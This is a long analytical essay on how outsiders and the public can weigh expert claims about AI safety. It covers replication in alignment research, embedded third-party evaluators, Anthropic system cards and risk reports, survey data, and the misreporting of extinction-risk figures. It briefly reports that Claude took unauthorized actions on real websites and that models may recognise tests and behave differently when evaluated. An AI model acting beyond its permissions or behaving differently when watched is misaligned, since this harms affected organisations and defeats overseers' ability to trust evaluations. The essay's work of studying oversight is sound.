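*Dangers of deference* distinguishes believing what someone says from adopting beliefs inferred from their actions. Suppose a respected researcher joins an AI company. A newcomer may conclude that he trusts its safety plan, even though he took the job because he hoped to change the plan or needed the salary. Inferring beliefs from actions is safe in the cascade model because the model assumes that everyone wants only to be right. *Dangers of deference* also advises people to give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves.

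A newcomer can act on the better-informed view while recording her own impression and checking it later. This takes more effort than simply deferring to the experts or ignoring them, but it gives her practice in forming her own judgments without risking her career on her first guesses.

### How often anyone checks an alignment result

Forecasts are hard to check before the date arrives, but researchers can repeat one another's experiments on AI systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study that looked for signs of such checking. Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

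Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about testing them for unsafe behaviour, two about the inner workings of neural networks and one about robustness. Nine of the ten discussed the limits or remaining risks of their work. Only the four papers on safety testing and robustness reported worst-case tests, which are the subject of such papers. Only one paper met his standard for sharing materials, and only one met his standard for complete reporting.

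With none out of ten, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 27.8 per cent

where n is the number of papers and z is 1.96. Navaie infers that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. The interval allows for the small sample, but not for mistakes in judging the papers. Navaie judged all ten himself, and he was arguing for rules that would require such verification. He calls the results indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two people judging each. If that also found none, the upper limit would fall to about 11 per cent.

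His measure also counts only checks that a paper cites, and a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. The pilot may therefore show that researchers usually publish before outsiders have checked their work, as in most sciences, and not that outsiders never check it.

Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several practices. He describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every area, but in his table they average about 0.6, and a score of 1 means partial compliance. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83 per cent of the scores. This evidence suggests a shortage of independent checking, but it is limited.

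As a remedy, he proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would have to share their materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence and keep a register of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would also have to commission at least one independent attempt to refute it. The requirements would increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly need to label conjectures as such, while a company that used a claim to justify releasing a model would have to follow the whole code.

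Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but they would have to publish a record of the decision, and could show the material to vetted outsiders. A lottery would choose some important claims for independent testing, so that nobody could steer the checkers towards easy ones. Navaie concedes that a company adopting the code alone would take on burdens its rivals avoided. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators should require it, and that funders should set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Nobody has yet tested whether the code makes research more reliable.

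### What outsiders can check at an AI company

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. *Have we already lost*, a 2026 opinion piece, estimates that Anthropic alone has a majority of AI safety talent, weighted by skill. If that is roughly right, many of the people most able to check Anthropic's claims work there.

The easiest evidence to obtain is what a company publishes. With each model release, Anthropic issues a system card describing the model's tests and their results. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and has begun to publish separate reports on how its models behave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but the public cannot check that judgment because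 the company withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, so they can check at least their own cases.

Outside testers can provide better evidence if they see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo tests AI systems and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound, because a tester who receives a model a few days before release cannot learn from it what happened during training.

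Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

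Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An evaluator without equity therefore still has a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR also works with Anthropic, and has reviewed its risk reports and tested its models. An outsider who counted each piece of METR's work as separate confirmation would therefore be counting one organisation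 several times.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. This would give other experts something specific to agree or disagree with and make it easier to see which claims nobody outside the developer had examined.

### One system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), published on 1 September, covers one model that Anthropic released with two levels of safeguards. Three findings in its summary had different amounts of outside support:

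| Finding | Who had checked it |
|---|---|
| The model remains well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers at AI research | Anthropic, with consistent results from METR's tests |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", no longer "very low" | Anthropic, in its August risk report, which METR reviewed |
| The model's responses to requests covered by the usage policy are mixed compared with its predecessor's | Anthropic, using its standard tests |

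METR's tests supported a finding about what the model can do. The second finding is the main alignment claim because it concerns what the model might try to do. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk after disclosing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, which is some evidence that it does not always choose the answer that makes it look good. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported that METR had questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

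Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why an outside review of the method matters. Anthropic concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad ones, the training process and direct assessment of the models. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but not if one mistake could undermine them all. One possible mistake, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can find errors in the argument but is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude is safe.

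METR had agreed with Anthropic on AI research, but its later estimate was used to challenge the company. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (late September 2026) states that the company's measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects that Anthropic could not be confident in its decision given that estimate.

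METR's figure applied to a newer internal model, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. The central estimate is just below two and the range extends well above it, so there is little basis for confidence either way. Without METR's estimate, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account of how fast its own research was going.

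## How the public receives expert claims about AI safety

Most voters will never read a system card or METR's review of one. They learn what experts think about AI from headlines, interviews and campaigners, and how they respond depends partly on whom they trust.

### Where the public and the experts differ

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, defined as people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

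The public and the experts had similar levels of concern about several particular dangers. About two thirds of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. They differed on job losses, which highly concerned 56 per cent of the public but only 25 per cent of the experts.

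AI researchers and the British public, too, disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, compare the views of 4,260 AI researchers worldwide with earlier polls of the British public. More than a third of the public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, but fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers agreed. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

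Experts also seem readier to see great risk and great benefit in the same technology. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. On average, the experts rated them as less risky than the public did. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so high perceived risk went with low perceived benefit more strongly among the public. People who see high risk and little benefit in AI may doubt the sincerity of a researcher who builds it while warning that it might kill everybody, but the researcher could think that both the benefits and the dangers are large.

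Pew's expert figures cover only the people who replied. Among them, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

The public was still pessimistic about AI in February 2026, when Pew surveyed another 5,119 adults. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40 per cent expected it to be bad. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About two thirds of all adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent thought too slowly, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were split evenly between wanting faster and slower progress.

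### Scientists, companies and government

A person can distrust AI without distrusting the people who study it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, but this does not show whether they would believe researchers such as Hinton.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked American adults to rate AI scientists and scientists in general on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2025 AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was more than twice as large for trustworthiness, at 2.97 against 3.56. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on the item about unintended consequences. People seem fairly willing to believe that AI scientists know their subject, but less willing to believe that they are honest or careful.

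It is hard to say what this means for warnings, because "AI scientists" could mean the people building the systems or the people warning about them, and someone who thinks the builders are reckless may be more likely to believe a warning about them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found that Americans with more trust in science were less concerned about AI, but it measured trust in science as optimism about what science and technology do for society, so the finding doesn't show that these people would ignore a scientist who told them to worry.

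Pew's questions about companies and government are easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage of respondents with little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly, or that the government will regulate it effectively. The 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center (2026).

| | Experts, 2024 | Public, 2024 | Public, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. companies | 55% | 59% | 59% |
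| U.S. government | 53% | 62% | 67% |

Experts and the public distrust both institutions to a similar degree. Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those in business.

Views of AI scientists were barely partisan in early 2025. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives, whereas the gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and had been 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. The parties' opinions of institutions are diverging faster. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while the share of Democrats who said the same rose by 20 points to 74 per cent. The change of president in 2025 probably explains much of this. A gap has also opened over companies, which 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent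 of Republicans now distrust. If the public comes to associate warnings about AI with one party, those warnings may meet the kind of resistance that climate scientists face.

### Telling people that experts agree

Campaigners and researchers have tried to narrow such gaps by consensus messaging, which means telling people what share of experts accept a claim. The theory is that people underestimate how far experts agree, and that correcting their estimate makes them more likely to accept the claim, worry about the issue and eventually support action. Psychologists call this estimate a "gateway belief". Landrum and Slater note that there is heated debate over whether the later steps follow.

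The largest international test concerns climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group also read that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read neither statement.

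Većkalov and colleagues report each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the answers. If answers follow a bell curve, *d* also tells us what share of the control group would fall below the average person who read the message. With no effect, that share would be 50 per cent. For the 97 per cent message the results were:

| Outcome | *d* | Share of control group below average reader |
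|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message substantially corrected people's estimates, changed their beliefs very little, and probably did not increase their support for action. Adding the 88 per cent figure had no further effect on worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. The message corrected estimates more among people who distrusted climate scientists, apparently because their estimates started further from the truth.

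The effects on belief may have been small because participants had little to correct, rather than because they were stubborn. Before reading anything, they already thought on average that about 85 per cent of climate scientists agreed, so learning that the figure is 97 per cent gave them little new evidence about the climate. Two thirds of the participants had degrees, and a less educated sample might have had more to correct.

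A more serious criticism, raised by Kahan, is that the effects may not persist outside experiments, where people hear competing messages and have loyalties to defend. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found that the information changed people's beliefs in the short run but didn't make them more likely to favour policy action or give money. Many recipients doubted that the information was true. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* also found that a message about vaccines raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, but it found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

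There is at least one exception. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found that telling people in the Czech Republic what doctors thought led to a lasting increase in vaccination. This may be because people trust doctors, the advice came during an emergency, and anyone could act on it by making an appointment. Most people have no such definite way to act on a warning about superintelligence.

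### What is known about messages on AI

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to messages about expert consensus on the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research indirectly. The messages made people perceive more agreement among experts, which raised hope and favourable beliefs about AI, and these in turn increased support. No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond when told how many experts think AI might cause a catastrophe.

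The closest evidence is about how people respond to arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent during the Harvard book event in March 2026. There was no comparison group, and people who go to such an event may be unusually open to its message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern more. Some of these researchers work for campaigning organisations, and they were looking for messages that move people, which are not necessarily those with the best evidence.

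People can also reject an expert statement without rejecting its main claim. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that some people disagreed with it because of the comparison, and may still have thought AI very dangerous.

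Hearing expert estimates could even reassure people. If the Harvard audience had heard only that the median researcher put the risk at 10 per cent, those who deferred to researchers should have become less worried.

### When experts disagree in public

A claim that experts disagree can cancel the effect of a consensus message. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people in which the message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when people also read a claim that scientists do not agree, and that claim alone lowered estimates by 9 points. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that news coverage giving contrarians equal space also lowers estimates of agreement, though a consensus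 message shown alongside it can offset the effect.

People also respond to low consensus figures. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, participants who read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed raised their estimates of the consensus, while those who read that 63 per cent agreed lowered theirs. Većkalov and colleagues suspect that even 88 per cent may be too low to persuade. A little dissent can be a sign that experts think independently, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is.

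Warning people in advance that someone may try to mislead them about the expert consensus works for climate change. It would be wrong for AI extinction, because experts really do disagree about it. A broadcaster who invites one alarmed computer scientist and one sceptic is giving a fair picture of the field, and teaching the audience to see the sceptic as a source of misinformation would leave them less informed.

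These experiments vary how many experts agree, but they don't test how people respond to a single expert who is very uncertain. An expert answering honestly about superintelligence would often say something like "I think the risk is 10 per cent, but I wouldn't be surprised if it were 1 or 50."

### The journey of the 10 per cent figure

On TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited AI Impacts' survey of researchers. He said the median view was roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The institute thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe.

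The number is right, and Scher signalled that he was speaking loosely. But AI Impacts had asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a respondent who expected people to survive under the control of machines could have answered 10 per cent while thinking it very unlikely that everyone would die. Viewers also could not tell that almost half of the researchers gave a figure below 10 per cent, or that the result came from only about 8 per cent of the people invited.

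A fair summary is that about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would eventually wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power, and the rest thought it less likely.

Journalists had misreported the previous survey in a different way. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of AI posing an existential threat. The 5 per cent was a median, which means that at least half the answers were 5 per cent or higher and at least half were 5 per cent or lower, not that a majority gave the same answer. Saying that AI could pose an existential threat is also a much weaker claim than saying that it will destroy humanity, even when both are given only a 5 per cent chance.

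O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all, because they say it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and hides how unsure they are. In their survey, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main concern, a figure that is just as easy to misuse. Worries about alignment and control were coded separately and made up another 4 per cent of the answers. The two categories are small even together, but anyone who quotes the 3 per cent as the share of researchers who worry about losing control of AI leaves out more than half of them.

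### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Pew's surveys predate the episode, so they don't measure how the public responded to it.

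Hubinger's figure sounds like the one Scher quoted, but it is far more alarming because it covers only ten years and excludes disempowerment. Someone who heard both might reasonably but wrongly think that one of Anthropic's lead researchers had confirmed the survey.

Both men had seen things that outsiders had not. They also had interests that could have biased them, though it isn't obvious in which direction. A company may gain if people think its products are immensely powerful, and an alignment team may gain if people think alignment is urgent. But telling the public that your employer's work might kill everyone is unlikely to please your employer. Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he meant what he said.

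It is weaker evidence that he was right. Suppose the leading companies employ 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of resigning in public protest this year if the danger is severe but only 1 in 500 if it is slight. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one resigns is then

- If the danger is severe: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent
- If the danger is slight: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5 per cent

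In a large enough workforce, somebody will probably be frightened enough to resign whether or not the danger is severe. If we expect ten resignations when it is severe and two when it is not, news that somebody has resigned would multiply the odds of severe danger by less than 1.2. The number of people who resign would be more informative.

An insider's stated reasons for leaving may be more informative than his departure itself, but his access helps with some claims more than others. Coxon was well placed to know what Anthropic was trying to build and how seriously his colleagues took safety, but he had no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody had built one.

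CBS News also quoted Max Tegmark of MIT, who put the chance of losing control within a few decades at well above 50 per cent if the race continues unchecked. The report cited a petition from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, so a reader who treated his estimate and the petition as independent warnings would be double-counting.

The same report included sceptics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near matching humans' general capabilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought that matching them would take years, if not decades. Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to be wary of the longer estimates. But Mitchell's remark is about present systems, so she could be right even if Hubinger is right about the next decade.

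Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is harder for a non-expert to dismiss. He thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, so his credentials give Sanders no reason to believe Hinton instead. Field places LeCun at one end of the range of prominent experts, with an estimate of the risk of effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at the other, with 99 per cent.

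According to TVW, LeCun thinks the biggest danger from AI is that a few organisations will control the systems through which people get their information. Kokotajlo, who is among the most alarmed experts, told his followers in September that even if companies learned to control superintelligence, they would have created the most intense concentration of power in history. The two men disagree about whether machines will escape human control, but both fear what would happen if a few people controlled them. Viewers would not learn of this shared fear from their extinction estimates alone.
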